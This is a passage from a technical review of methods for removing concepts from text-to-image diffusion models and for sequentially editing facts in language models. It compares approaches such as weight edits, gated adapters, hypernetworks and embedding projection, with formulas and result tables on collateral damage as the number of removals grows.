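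UCE's figures are less reliable. Its general accuracy fell from 89% to 39% after a single removal, far more damage than Gandikota and colleagues or Amara and colleagues found. Unsuitable settings probably contributed, and they would have made the later figures worse too.

Apart from LACU, the methods that preserved the most also removed less. After ten requests, about a quarter of the pictures from DUGE and SculpMem still showed the target.

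The first of LACU's three measures is to choose an anchor for each prompt rather than for each concept. To remove "apple", it maps a logo on a laptop lid to another technology company's logo, and a sliced apple on a cutting board to a sliced red fruit. A language model proposes ten replacements for each prompt. LACU runs the current model on the same noisy inputs with the original prompt and with each replacement, then picks the replacement that changes the model's noise predictions least. Mapping a prompt to a close replacement requires only a small change to the model.

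The second measure uses the same distance to find the ten concepts that the model treats as most similar to the target. During training, the model has to keep predicting the same noise for these neighbours as it did before the request. The third is the familiar penalty on changes to the weights.

George and colleagues tested how much each part of the method contributes. After ten removals, the full method's accuracy was 74% on related concepts and 87% in general. Using one fixed anchor per concept lowered these figures to 41% and 55%, and choosing replacements and neighbours by CLIP similarity lowered them to 61% and 78%. Accuracy on related concepts fell to 39% without the training on neighbours, but only to 61% without the weight penalty. Most of the protection for related concepts therefore comes from retraining on them rather than from limiting drift.

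LACU chooses new anchors at every request, which also avoids a problem that arises only when requests come in sequence. A provider might map Snoopy to "dog" and later be asked to remove dogs. A method with a fixed anchor could then map "dog" to itself, which removes nothing. In such cases LACU still removed the target, only slightly more slowly.

The main comparison doesn't include joint removal, so it doesn't show how much of the gap between sequential and joint removal LACU closes. Each removal takes about an hour on three H100 processors, so a thousand requests would take about six weeks of continuous training. George and colleagues describe hundreds or thousands of removals as an open challenge. They also find styles harder to remove than objects or people, because styles share so many features with other pictures.

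### Stable removal is only half of stability

Later requests can also cause the opposite failure by bringing back a concept that was removed earlier. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present MiM-MU as resilient to this in *Compensation-free Machine Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models by Eliminating the Mutual Information*. MiM-MU trains the model's prediction for a prompt naming the target concept to match the original model's prediction without a prompt. This is ESD's training target with η = 0, so the concept's name stops having an effect. The method has no separate term that protects retained concepts.

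One experiment removed six styles in sequence and compared MiM-MU with SalUn, which retrains on retained concepts to repair the damage from removal. The first two rows of figures show how completely the first style was removed, and the last two show average accuracy on other styles and objects.

| Measure | After 1 | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | After 5 | After 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First style removed, MiM-MU | 98.0 | 99.0 | 98.0 | 99.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
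| First style removed, SalUn | 84.0 | 79.0 | 78.0 | 65.0 | 67.0 | 64.0 |
| Retained accuracy, MiM-MU | 90.9 | 86.6 | 80.6 | 77.3 | 70.3 | 67.5 |
| Retained accuracy, SalUn | 85.4 | 80.3 | 71.4 | 65.4 | 63.2 | 60.2 |

The claim that MiM-MU is resilient holds for removal. The first style removed did not reappear with MiM-MU, while with SalUn it was back in more than a third of pictures by the end. But MiM-MU's retained accuracy, though higher than SalUn's at the start, fell almost as much between the first and sixth removals, by 23 points compared with 25.

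One result appears to favour removing concepts one by one. In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) found that this can eliminate a target more thoroughly than removing them all at once. Their targets were everyday objects, and the concepts they removed for each object were its variants. "Couch" had 63 variants, including "red couch", "large couch" and "small red wooden couch". The models still drew couches when all the variants were removed together, but mostly didn't when they were removed progressively. The same was true of teddy bears.

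This list is unusual because every item on it names the same object, so removing 63 kinds of couch in sequence amounts to removing couches 63 times. Suppose each edit moves "couch" 40% of the remaining distance to its anchor. After two edits it has moved 64% of the way, and after five it has moved 92%. Retained concepts that each edit also shifts would keep moving too, but the comparison by Saha and colleagues measures only whether the target disappears. It is evidence that repetition strengthens removal, which is compatible with the finding that sequences of edits damage other concepts.

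### Twenty thousand edits to a language model

The removal sequences tested on image models stop at about a dozen unrelated concepts. Language models have been edited in sequences more than a thousand times longer, but those edits rewrite facts instead of removing concepts. An edit might change the model's answer to "The president of the United States is" from one name to another. It succeeds if the model gives the new name for that prompt and its paraphrases, even if the old name could still come out in some other context, whereas a removal fails if any prompt brings the target back. Long runs of fact edits are therefore weak evidence about how thoroughly a model can forget, but better evidence about collateral damage, because each edit, like a removal, slightly changes a matrix that many other inputs use.

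The standard methods edit the feed-forward layers. In each layer, a matrix W maps a key k, which represents the subject of the question, to a value v, which carries information about the answer. MEMIT (2023) calculates the value that would produce the new answer and changes W to map k to that value. AlphaEdit (2024) confines the change to the null space of the keys for existing knowledge and also takes earlier edits into account.

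In *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) applied all 20,877 edits in CounterFact one at a time. CounterFact is a collection of false facts for testing editing methods. The table shows the results after the last edit. "New" is how often the model rates the new answer as more likely than the old one, and "nearby" is how often it still prefers the correct answer for related facts that should not change. A broken model with no real preference scores about 50 on both. The last row shows the results with a fix called Norm-Anchor Scaling added.

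| Method | Llama3-8B, new | Llama3-8B, nearby | Qwen2.5-7B, new | Qwen2.5-7B, nearby | GPT-J, new | GPT-J, nearby |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 7.2 | 89.8 | 12.6 | 86.2 | 15.1 | 83.7 |
| MEMIT | 51.0 | 49.1 | 51.3 | 48.7 | 49.5 | 50.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 66.3 | 50.0 | 84.6 | 69.0 | 62.7 | 54.7 |
| With Norm-Anchor Scaling | 98.0 | 60.4 | 90.4 | 73.2 | 98.7 | 60.8 |

MEMIT broke all three models. AlphaEdit did badly on two of them but kept Qwen2.5 partly working, so the outcome depends on the model as well as the method. The damage extended beyond facts. On Llama3-8B, scores on general language tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, fell close to zero within about 4,000 edits under every method without the fix.

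### Why the weights can grow exponentially

The explanation in *Norm Anchors* starts from a simplified update:

Wₙ = Wₙ₋₁ + (v_new − v_old)kᵀ/‖k‖².

Here v_old = Wₙ₋₁k is the value that the matrix currently returns for the key. The update replaces it with v_new and leaves the output unchanged for any key perpendicular to k. The size of the matrix, measured as the sum of its squared entries, therefore changes only through that one replacement:

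‖Wₙ‖² = ‖Wₙ₋₁‖² + (‖v_new‖² − ‖v_old‖²)/‖k‖².

If the key has length 2, the old value length 1 and the new value length 3, the matrix's squared norm increases by (9 − 1)/4 = 2. The norm grows whenever the new value is longer than the old one.

A fixed increase per edit would make the squared norm grow in a straight line. But the editor calculates v_new on the model as it stands after all earlier edits, and a larger matrix leads to longer values. Measurements in *Norm Anchors* show that the squared lengths of both v_new and v_old increase roughly in proportion to ‖W‖², with a larger factor for v_new. Call the factors s_new and s_old, and let K be the typical value of 1/‖k‖². Each edit then multiplies the squared norm by about

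R = 1 + K(s_new − s_old),

plus a constant. Since s_new is larger than s_old, R is greater than 1 and the growth is exponential. With R = 1.005, for example, 1,000 edits multiply the squared norm by about 147 and the norm itself by about 12. For MEMIT on both Llama-3 and GPT-J, the logarithm of the norm did increase in a nearly straight line, as the formula predicts, and editing success fell as the norm rose.

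Norm-Anchor Scaling breaks this loop with one extra line of code. The editor measures the typical length of v_new on the unedited model, then rescales every later v_new to that length without changing its direction. Because v_new can no longer lengthen while v_old still lengthens with the matrix, the difference between them shrinks and the norm settles at a finite level. In a test of 1,000 separate edits, the rescaling didn't make single edits less effective on average.

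On Llama3-8B, the fix postponed MEMIT's collapse from 400 edits to 1,500. AlphaEdit, which had collapsed after 4,000 edits, lasted through the whole sequence with the fix. Norm growth is only part of the problem, since the model edited with MEMIT still collapsed after the fix had suppressed the explosive growth. MEMIT ignores earlier edits when it makes new ones, so edits can overwrite one another even when the matrix's norm stays normal.

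### Exponential, linear, logarithmic or not at all

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) derive different growth rates for the same family of methods in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*. Their upper limits on how large the matrix can become after t edits depend on how the method treats earlier edits.

Let r be the residual of an edit, meaning the correction to the output that it needs, and let K₀ contain keys for the knowledge that the model should keep. A method such as MEMIT adds

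r kᵀ(kkᵀ + K₀K₀ᵀ)⁻¹

to the weights each time. If r can't exceed some fixed length, neither can this term, so t edits move the weights by at most t times a constant. The limit is linear.

AlphaEdit and similar methods add the keys of all earlier edits to the sum inside the brackets. That sum grows in proportion to t, so the largest possible step shrinks in proportion to 1/t. Relative to the first step, the total after t edits is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/t, which is roughly the logarithm of t. After 10,000 edits, the total is about 9.8 times the first step, compared with 10,000 times under the linear limit.

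A batch edit, the equivalent of joint removal, calculates a single change for all the edits. It multiplies a sum over the edits by the inverse of another sum over the edits. Both sums grow at the same rate, so the upper bound on the size of the change doesn't increase with the number of edits, t. The joint models in the image experiments also stayed at about the same distance from the original weights however many concepts were removed.

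These limits and the exponential growth in *Norm Anchors* rest on different assumptions, so they don't contradict each other. The linear and logarithmic limits hold only if the residuals, the differences between old and new values, stay below a fixed length. In *Norm Anchors*, repeated editing makes the values longer as the matrix grows, and the residuals can grow with them, so no fixed limit applies. The nearly straight lines on the logarithmic plots make it doubtful that residuals stay bounded in MEMIT as people normally run it.

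### A sequence that ends where a joint edit would

*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* also gives a sequential update that produces exactly the same weights as a batch edit at every step. With equal weights on new and old knowledge, it simplifies to

Wⱼ₊₁ = Wⱼ + (v − Wⱼk)kᵀA⁻¹,

where A is K₀K₀ᵀ plus the sum of kkᵀ over every edit so far, including the new one. The editor has to store A, which stays the same size, but not the earlier edits. Statisticians know this as recursive least squares.

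The formula is close to what history-aware methods already do. If their residual is v − Wⱼk, the gap between the desired value and what the current weights return, the two updates can differ only in the choice of v. A batch edit calculates every v on the original model, while a sequential editor normally calculates it on a model that earlier edits have changed. On this reading, both papers point to the same remedy, which is to tie each new value to the original model, although one ties only the vector's length and the other ties the whole vector.

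On the instruction-tuned version of Llama3-8B, MEMIT and AlphaEdit both failed after about 2,000 sequential edits, whereas batch editing still worked after 10,000. In theory, the exact sequential update should match the batch result, but Liu, Liu and colleagues warn that rounding errors can build up over a long run of edits.

The same approach works for closed-form edits of image models. UCE's formula for Δ also uses two running sums, one over the targets and one over all listed embeddings. When a request arrives, the provider can update both sums and apply the new Δ to the original W. The result is the same as removing the full list at once, whatever order the requests came in.

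For closed-form edits, the extra damage from editing in sequence comes from the update rule, and a better rule can eliminate it. Fine-tuning has no equivalent fix, because no pair of running sums can record the effects of earlier training. Continued training on neighbouring concepts and penalties on drift only approximate the result of starting again from the original model.

Neither kind of editing avoids the damage that comes with a longer list of edits. A UCE edit that matches the joint result also has the same losses. The same limit appears in language models at a much larger scale. With Norm-Anchor Scaling, Llama3-8B learned 98% of its 20,877 new facts, but its accuracy on nearby facts fell from 89.8% to 60.4%, on a measure where a broken model scores about 50%.

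## Do small add-on modules for each concept avoid the problem?

An adapter leaves the original weights unchanged, so switching it off restores the original model exactly. While it is on, however, a simple adapter affects pictures in the same way as a weight edit. The most common kind, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), adds the product of two thin matrices to a layer:

y = Wx + ABx.

Here x is the layer's input and W is the original matrix. B reduces the input to r numbers, and A turns those numbers into a full-sized correction. The rank r is small. If W has 640 rows and 768 columns, it contains 491,520 numbers, while an adapter of rank 5 contains 7,040, about 1.4% as many.

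An adapter that adds ABx to a layer's output Wx gives (W + AB)x, the same output as if an editor had added the matrix AB to W. An adapter for "horse" can therefore change "donkey" just as an edit can. Whether adapters do better than weight edits depends on how they are trained and combined, and above all on whether they have a gate.

### An adapter with one internal dimension

Lyu and colleagues set the rank to 1 in their adapter, the concept-semipermeable membrane (SPM). Its formula is

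y = Wx + (v_regᵀx) v_sig.

The dot product v_regᵀx measures how strongly the input matches the pattern the adapter has learned, and the adapter adds the vector v_sig in proportion to it. If the dot product is 0.9 for a Snoopy prompt and 0.1 for a waterfall prompt, the waterfall prompt receives a ninth of the Snoopy prompt's correction, in the same direction.

One part of the training loss resembles that of ESD. It pushes the noise prediction for the target towards the prediction for its anchor, and further away from the target's original prediction. The other part, Latent Anchoring, penalises changes to other concepts. Instead of writing prompts for these concepts, Lyu and colleagues sample text embeddings at random, with a probability proportional to

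(1 − |cos(c, target)|)^α,

where cos is the cosine similarity between an embedding c and the target's. With α = 2, an embedding with a similarity of 0.1 is 81 times as likely to appear as one with a similarity of 0.9. They chose this rule so that synonyms of the target would fade along with it. The drawback is that it protects close neighbours least, and those are the concepts that removal damages most.

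When the adapter is in use, a gate multiplies its correction by γ, the larger of two scores: the CLIP similarity between the prompt and the target's name, and the share of the name's tokens that appear in the prompt. The second score is included because CLIP similarity can be too low for a long prompt. "The swirling night sky above the village, in the style of Van Gogh" has a similarity of only 0.46 to "Van Gogh", but it contains the whole name, so γ is 1.

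Counting tokens can open a target's gate for someone else who shares part of the target's name. If Amy Adams is a target and each of her names is one token, a prompt for Amy Poehler contains half of the target's tokens, so the gate opens at least halfway. The published formula also has no cut-off, so any prompt with some similarity to a target opens that target's gate slightly.

The table shows how much pictures of the retained concepts differed from the original model's as Lyu and colleagues removed Snoopy, then Mickey Mouse as well, then SpongeBob too. The numbers are FID scores, so lower is better.

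| Retained concept | ESD, 1 removed | ESD, 2 removed | ESD, 3 removed | SPM, 1 removed | SPM, 2 removed | SPM, 3 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pikachu | 72.2 | 114.3 | 137.2 | 18.6 | 26.7 | 33.2 |
| Dog | 45.9 | 51.1 | 50.8 | 10.1 | 13.5 | 14.7 |
| Legislator | 55.2 | 64.7 | 74.0 | 7.4 | 16.0 | 20.7 |

SPM did much less damage than ESD, but the damage still grew. The figure for "legislator" nearly tripled, although legislators have little to do with cartoon characters. This suggests that several adapters were acting on a prompt that should have left all the gates closed.

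SPM also removed Snoopy less thoroughly than ESD did. With only "Snoopy" and its anchor as possible labels, CLIP assigned the anchor to 20% of SPM's edited pictures and 78% of ESD's. Lyu and colleagues use sample pictures to argue that SPM's removal is sufficient.

Their longest test adds adapters until the model has 20 targets. In the samples, the other methods' pictures of retained concepts deteriorate as targets are added, while SPM's stay close to the originals. A few samples can show that SPM preserves these concepts better, but they can't establish how fast its own damage grows.

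*Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* (Tu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test, which tried to remove 30 objects, 30 celebrities and four sexual phrases together. With SPM, a classifier still recognised 65% of the pictures of target objects, compared with 9% for MACE.

### Adding adapters together

When a model carries n SPM adapters, each layer adds all their corrections:

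y = Wx + Σᵢ γᵢ (v_reg,ᵢᵀx) v_sig,ᵢ.

When every γᵢ equals 1, this is again a fixed matrix, and each target adds one term to the movement of every retained concept, as in UCE. If each adapter moves an unrelated concept by 1% of the distance it moves its own target, 2,000 adapters that move it in unrelated directions shift it by about 45% of that distance.

Adapters trained separately also cannot correct for overlaps with one another, as UCE can by calculating all its terms together. An adapter for Snoopy trained alone, for example, cannot account for the one for Mickey Mouse. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that with several adapters "the overall generations inevitably become entangled", and they introduced the gate to limit this.

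### Merging adapters into the weights

MACE, by Lu and colleagues, trains a separate adapter for each concept but merges them all before anyone uses the model. It starts with a closed-form edit that removes traces of the target concept from the words around it. In "a photo of the airplane at night", the edit gives "night" the key and value it would have had in "a photo of the sky at night", and does not change those of "airplane".

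MACE then trains a LoRA adapter for each target, using eight generated pictures and 50 training steps. If the target is "airplane", a segmentation program marks the airplane in each picture, and training reduces the attention from that area to the word "airplane". Training mostly uses the late stages of generation, so it has little effect on the early stages that all portraits share.

To merge the adapters, MACE looks for a single matrix W* that minimises

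Σᵢ Σⱼ ‖W*eᵢⱼ − (W′ + ΔWᵢ)eᵢⱼ‖² + λ Σₚ ‖W*eₚ − Weₚ‖².

W′ is the matrix after the closed-form edit, ΔWᵢ is the adapter for target i, and the eᵢⱼ are embeddings from prompts about that target. The first sum fits W* to each adapter's output on that adapter's own target only. The second fits it to the original outputs for a set of other embeddings eₚ. This is the same kind of compromise as in UCE, except that the desired outputs come from trained adapters rather than from anchors.

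Lu and colleagues tested these steps by removing 100 celebrities. The figures are the percentages of pictures that a face detector recognised.

| Version | Targets | Retained |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-form edit only | 67.79 | 85.05 |
| Edit and adapters, merged by weighted sum | 0.08 | 32.16 |
| Edit and adapters, merged by the equation | 18.70 | 61.78 |
| Full MACE, with training on late stages | 4.31 | 84.56 |

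The weighted sum removed nearly all of the targets, along with most of the retained celebrities. This is surprising because the weights add up to one, so with equal weights each adapter would act at only 1% of its strength, and most targets should survive. The likely reason is that an average preserves whatever the adapters have in common. If they all weaken features shared by celebrities' names, the average weakens those features at full strength for every celebrity.

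The equation avoids this because it uses each adapter only for its own target. But the result is still one matrix with no gate, so the limits on fixed linear edits still apply. The adapters help determine what the edit should do, but they don't increase its capacity. Lu and colleagues report a decline as the number of targets rises from 10 to 100, and warn that it could prevent the removal of thousands. In the test with 2,072 concepts, MACE could barely distinguish targets from retained concepts.

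### What a gate can do that a matrix cannot

In the two-dimensional example, the exact edit that turned Snoopy into a dog moved Mickey Mouse 4/3 as far as it moved Snoopy. No matrix could have avoided this, because Mickey's embedding was a combination of Snoopy's and the dog's. Unlike a matrix, a gate can have a threshold, so it can apply the correction only to embeddings close to Snoopy's. The dot product with Snoopy's embedding is 1 for Snoopy, 0.96 for Mickey and 0.8 for the dog. If the gate opens only above 0.98, Snoopy moves all the way to the dog and Mickey doesn't move.

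The example also shows that the margin can be narrow. The embeddings of Snoopy and Mickey are about 16 degrees apart, and the gate opens for embeddings within about 11 degrees of Snoopy's. If the other words in a prompt turn Snoopy's embedding by 12 degrees, the gate stays closed and Snoopy appears. If they turn Mickey's embedding 5 degrees towards Snoopy's, the gate opens and a dog appears instead of Mickey.

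Concept Pinpoint Eraser (CPE) puts a gate of this general kind on the text side of the generator. It adds a correction to the key and value projections, and a "residual attention gate" sets the size of that correction as a non-linear function of the token's embedding. The gate can therefore suppress the correction for a whole set of retained embeddings, including those that a fixed matrix would have to move. Training alternates between removing the target concept and teaching the model to resist adversarial inputs that bring it back.

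Three of CPE's five authors later moved the gate to the image side. Lee, Lim and Chun, in *Localized Concept Erasure for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, introduced GLoCE (2025), which acts on the embeddings that the network holds for each region of the picture. For a region with embedding x, the output is

f(x) = (1 − s)x + s(Px + b).

When s is 0, the region stays as it was. When s is 1, the low-rank matrix P removes the target's main components and projects the rest onto those of the anchor, such as "a person", while b shifts the average towards the anchor's. The gate is

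s = σ(α(‖Vᵀ(x − β)‖² − γ)),

where σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. β is the average embedding for a generic celebrity, so subtracting it removes much of what celebrities have in common. V holds the directions that distinguish the target, and for celebrities GLoCE needs only one. The squared length is the region's score, γ is the threshold and α sets how sharply the gate opens. With α = 2 and γ = 4, for example, the gate is about 98% open at a score of 6 and 2% open at a score of 2.

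GLoCE calculates all these values from a few generated pictures, without training. To set the threshold, it finds retained concepts similar to the target, averages the highest score from each of their pictures, and adds a margin.

Because each region has its own value of s, GLoCE can change one person in a picture without changing another. SPM's gate can't do this, since a prompt that names a target opens it for the whole picture. To test this, Lee and colleagues removed 50 celebrities and used prompts that each named one target and one retained celebrity, such as "Anne Hathaway and Keanu Reeves in an official photo". A detector recognised 1.17% of the targets and 95.17% of the retained celebrities with GLoCE, compared with 9.50% and 81.83% with MACE.

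### Wrong openings and missed targets

If a gate opens for a retained concept, that concept receives a correction meant for another one. An actor who resembles a target, for example, might turn into a generic person. If a gate stays closed for its own target, the model still generates the target. Moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other, as GLoCE's results show. GLoCE sets the threshold using a margin, a number that multiplies the variance of the similar concepts' scores.

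| Gate | Targets recognised (%) | Retained recognised (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 0.67 | 74.83 |
| Margin 0.5 | 1.67 | 80.17 |
| Margin 1.0 | 1.67 | 85.83 |
| Margin 2.5 (standard) | 1.17 | 95.17 |
| Margin 5.0 | 6.50 | 97.83 |

The gate accounts for about 20 points of retained accuracy. A gate that opens too easily loses most of that gain, and one that opens too rarely lets more targets through.

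The test used 50 targets throughout, so it does not show how errors grow with the number of gates. A simple calculation gives an idea. If a gate opens wrongly on a retained prompt with probability p, and n gates make their errors independently, the chance that at least one opens is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is one in a thousand, this chance is 1% with 10 gates, 10% with 100 and 86% with 2,000. To keep it at 5% with 2,000 gates, each gate could open wrongly no more than about once in 39,000 prompts.

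Real gates do not open independently. A prompt for an actor may open the gates of several similar actors, while a prompt for a waterfall opens none. Errors therefore affect fewer prompts than the formula predicts, but those prompts may receive several wrong corrections at once. The average number of gates wrongly opened per prompt is still np, or two with 2,000 gates in this example.

Adding more gates doesn't directly cause more missed targets, because removing Snoopy, for example, depends only on Snoopy's own gate. But a provider who raises every gate's threshold to prevent wrong openings on a long list will miss more targets.

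CPE's results with 2,072 concepts are consistent with this. It still clearly separated the concepts to remove from the concepts to keep, but it lost many of those it was meant to keep. A plausible cause is that gates opened when they should have stayed closed, although the ratings don't show whether the losses came from this or from other side effects of the modules.

### One adapter for a group of similar concepts

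A long list usually contains many similar targets, which could share an adapter. In SuPLoRA, Tu and colleagues group targets by CLIP similarity and ask a language model to name each group's category, such as "bird" for jay, macaw and bald eagle. They then train one adapter per group, lowering attention to the targets as MACE does while preserving the rest of each training picture.

Removing many birds could also make the model forget what a bird looks like. To prevent this, SuPLoRA sets the matrix B before training so that its rows are perpendicular to the main directions of the embeddings for "bird", and then trains only A. For any embedding h that lies along those main directions, Bh = 0, so the correction ABh is zero whatever A contains. SPEED uses the same null-space idea, but protects a long list of retained concepts instead of one category. SuPLoRA's constraint does not directly protect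 a robin, because its embedding also has components outside the main "bird" directions.

Tu and colleagues varied the number of targets and the kind of concept. For 100 retained celebrities and 100 retained objects, the table shows the percentage of pictures that classifiers still recognised. Before any removal, classifiers recognised about 87% of celebrity pictures and 97% of object pictures across the full sets, which included the targets.

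| Removed | MACE, celebrities | MACE, objects | SuPLoRA, celebrities | SuPLoRA, objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 objects | 83.87 | 92.87 | 84.63 | 93.38 |
| 20 objects | 81.00 | 79.87 | 83.25 | 82.50 |
| 10 objects, 10 celebrities | 81.62 | 81.25 | 81.63 | 87.00 |
| 20 objects, 20 celebrities | 76.62 | 59.12 | 82.00 | 73.88 |
| 30 objects, 30 celebrities, 4 sexual phrases | 78.50 | 50.63 | 83.38 | 65.00 |

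SuPLoRA preserves more than MACE, especially with long lists, but its accuracy on retained objects still falls by about a third. (Elsewhere in the paper, the full method scores 61.50 instead of 65.00 on what appears to be the same test.)

The results also complicate the finding that damage stays close to the target. With 10 objects already removed, removing 10 more lowered MACE's score on retained objects by 13 points, while removing 10 celebrities instead lowered it by 12. For SuPLoRA, the drops were 11 and 6 points, respectively. A likely reason is that both methods end by using MACE's equation to merge their adapters, so edits for all kinds of targets interfere with each other in the same matrix. The earlier tests removed single concepts, so they would not reveal this.

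Grouping contributes little to preservation. Without it, average accuracy on retained concepts fell only from 72.94% to 72.50%, although the adapters took up four times as much space. Fixing B, which limits what the adapter can learn, produced about two thirds of the improvement over an ordinary LoRA adapter, and protecting the category produced the rest. Accuracy on retained objects was 56.50% with the ordinary adapter, 59.87% with B fixed at random values, and 61.50% with B chosen to protect the category.

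The savings also depend on how many targets share a category. In this test, all 30 celebrities belong to the category "person", but the 30 objects need 14 categories, eight of which contain a single target. Tu and colleagues concede that the method may work less well when targets have little in common.

### A network that writes the adapter

Instead of storing an adapter for each concept, a provider could train a network that produces one for each prompt. *HyperErase* (Sun, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) does this with a hypernetwork, a neural network that outputs weights for another network. A prompt about a church is meant to produce an adapter that removes churches, while a prompt outside the target list is meant to produce almost no change. The generator uses only one adapter at a time, so adapters cannot interfere with each other inside it.

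To make training examples for the hypernetwork, Sun and colleagues used ESD to remove each of 14 concepts in a separate run and saved 50 versions of each resulting adapter. The hypernetwork then learned to predict these adapters from prompts about the target concept. Trained on all 14 concepts together, it performed about as well as the separate ESD adapters. On a set of risky prompts, a detector found 359 exposed body parts with HyperErase and 357 with ESD, compared with 621 for the unedited model.

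But predicting adapters for many concepts creates a different form of interference. When the hypernetwork is uncertain, its predictions drift towards an average over the concepts, so the adapters have the wrong strength. Sun and colleagues correct for this by using the average strength of each concept's saved adapters. Without their corrections, the detector found 464 exposed body parts.

Interference becomes much worse when the hypernetwork learns concepts one after another. When it learned to remove nudity first and then 13 other concepts, the detector found 666 exposed body parts, more than in the unedited model's pictures. When it learned nudity last, the detector found 332. Objects learned first still appeared in 69% of pictures, compared with 4% for those learned last.

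HyperErase preserved the quality of everyday pictures throughout, whereas repeated removals with ESD destroyed it. HyperErase therefore moves catastrophic forgetting from the image generator to the hypernetwork, so the system forgets earlier removals rather than how to draw everyday pictures. Sun and colleagues did not protect against forgetting in this test, so rehearsing the earlier adapters might reduce the problem.

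One of their tests also gives a rough idea of how much damage the wrong adapter does. They produced adapters from prompts about target objects, then used them to generate other objects. The pictures showed the right object 63% of the time, or 71% with the version of HyperErase that had forgotten its early targets, whose adapters changed less. The wrong adapter therefore did moderate damage but rarely destroyed the picture.

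### Several targets in one picture

Gates and hypernetworks avoid interference mainly by keeping most adapters inactive. This doesn't help when a prompt names several targets, because their adapters all have to act at once. *MOSAIC* (Ko, Kim and Lee, 2026) addresses this case for FLUX.1-dev, a generator that can draw several recognisable characters in one scene.

At each generation step, FLUX predicts a vector field that specifies how every part of the picture should change next. For a prompt with Mario and a polar bear, Mosaic computes this field three times, once with the original model, once with the Mario adapter and once with the polar bear adapter. Mario is probably present where the Mario adapter changes the field most, so Mosaic uses the field from that adapter there. It uses the field from the polar bear adapter around the bear and the original field elsewhere. Mosaic does this for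 the first 21 steps and never adds the adapters' weight changes together.

On prompts with two target characters, Mosaic had an erasure success rate of 55%, compared with 29% for a version of MACE adapted to FLUX and 4% for EraseAnything, an earlier LoRA-based method. Mosaic still left many targets in place, but it preserved the other elements of the scene better than MACE did, scoring 0.93 against 0.81.

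Ko and colleagues drew their targets from a pool of 20 and put two or three in each picture. Each active adapter requires another run of the network at every step, so a provider with 2,000 adapters would first need a way to select the relevant ones. Mosaic separates the active adapters but does not provide a way to select them.

### Routing thousands of concepts through shared experts

MoEraser, the central module in Seo and colleagues' method ETC, handles both selection and sharing. It relies on their finding that a concept's embeddings cluster closely and vary in only a few directions. They fit a statistical distribution to each concept's embeddings and compute a mapping from the target's distribution to its anchor's. This gives the module examples of how a target should change across many sentences, rather than only when its name appears alone.

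MoEraser learns these mappings as a mixture of experts, a design that combines several small networks with a router. The router looks at an incoming embedding and determines which experts process it. In general form, the output is

Σₖ gₖ(e) Eₖ(e),

where Eₖ is an expert and gₖ(e) is the weight that the router gives it for the embedding e. Because these weights depend on e, the module is not a fixed matrix, and it can treat Snoopy and Mickey differently even when no single matrix could. Several targets can share an expert, so the design doesn't need a separate gate for each of 2,072 concepts.

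A router can still make mistakes. Each new target takes up part of the embedding space and leaves less room between targets and retained concepts, so the module has to tell them apart more precisely. At 2,072 concepts it did this better than any other method in the test, but still with some losses.

The designs differ in what they have to add for each new concept.

| Design | What grows with the list | What stays fixed |
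|---|---|---|
| SPM | Adapters, gates and small unwanted corrections | Original weights |
| CPE and GLoCE | Gated modules and chances of a wrong opening | Original weights |
| MACE | Training adapters and demands on the merged matrices | Size of the final model |
| SuPLoRA | Demands on the merged matrices, and adapters when a new category appears | Size of the final model |
| HyperErase | Saved adapters for training and mappings to remember | Size of the hypernetwork, one active adapter per prompt |
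| Mosaic | Stored adapters, and network runs when more targets share a picture | Original weights |
| MoEraser | Distributions and mappings to learn | One shared module in place of separate ones |

These differences matter most when a provider receives a new removal request. With SPM, GLoCE or Mosaic, it can add one module and leave the others alone. With MACE, it can keep the old adapters but has to merge them all again. A hypernetwork or a shared mixture of experts needs further training that includes the old targets, because training on the new target alone could bring the old concepts back.

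## Can the prompt or the activations be changed and the weights left alone?

Adapters keep the original weights but add trained parameters for the targets. A provider could instead change only the prompt's embeddings or the activations that the layers compute from them.

One early method that sounds like this turns out to edit weights after all. Bui, Doan and colleagues (2024), in *Removing Undesirable Concepts in Text-to-Image Generative Models with Learnable Prompts*, gave the cross-attention layers an extra prompt p, a set of trainable vectors that a layer either appends to the user's prompt or adds to it. Training alternates between p and the weights. The step for p lowers

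‖ε_θ'(c_e, p) − ε_θ(c_e)‖²,

where θ stands for the original weights, θ' for the edited ones and c_e for a prompt that names the target. It teaches p to bring the target back. The step for the weights then lowers

‖ε_θ'(c_e) − ε_θ(c_n)‖² + λ‖ε_θ'(c_e, p) − ε_θ(c_e)‖²,

where c_n is a neutral prompt such as "a photo". Without p, a request for the target should now give a neutral picture, and with p it should still give the target. Bui and colleagues reason that p serves as extra memory for the target, so removing the target disturbs the weights less. But the weights do change, and they are the part that has to stop producing the target, since p does the opposite and a provider has to leave it out. The method is weight editing with an aid to training.

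### Removing a direction from the prompt

SAFREE really does leave the weights alone. As Dai, Zou and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Compositional Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Hierarchically Grounded Semantic Surgery*, it projects the prompt's embeddings away from unsafe directions before they reach the image network. For a single target direction t of length 1, a projection replaces each token's embedding c with

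c − (c·t)t.

The subtraction takes out exactly as much of the target as the embedding contains.

Invented vectors for three concepts show what this does to a retained concept. Let Snoopy be (1, 0, 0), Mickey Mouse (0, 1, 0), and Pikachu, the retained concept, (0.6, 0.48, 0.64). All three vectors have length 1.

| Directions removed | What is left of Pikachu | Length |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0.6, 0.48, 0.64) | 1 |
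| Snoopy | (0, 0.48, 0.64) | 0.8 |
| Snoopy and Mickey Mouse | (0, 0, 0.64) | 0.64 |

When Mickey Mouse is removed after Snoopy, Pikachu's embedding also loses whatever it had in common with Mickey Mouse. In 768 dimensions the overlaps are usually smaller. If the target directions are perpendicular and a retained embedding points in a random direction, removing n targets typically moves the embedding by √(n/768) of its length, which is 4% for one target, 11% for ten and 36% for a hundred. Removing 768 independent directions reduces every prompt's embedding to zero.

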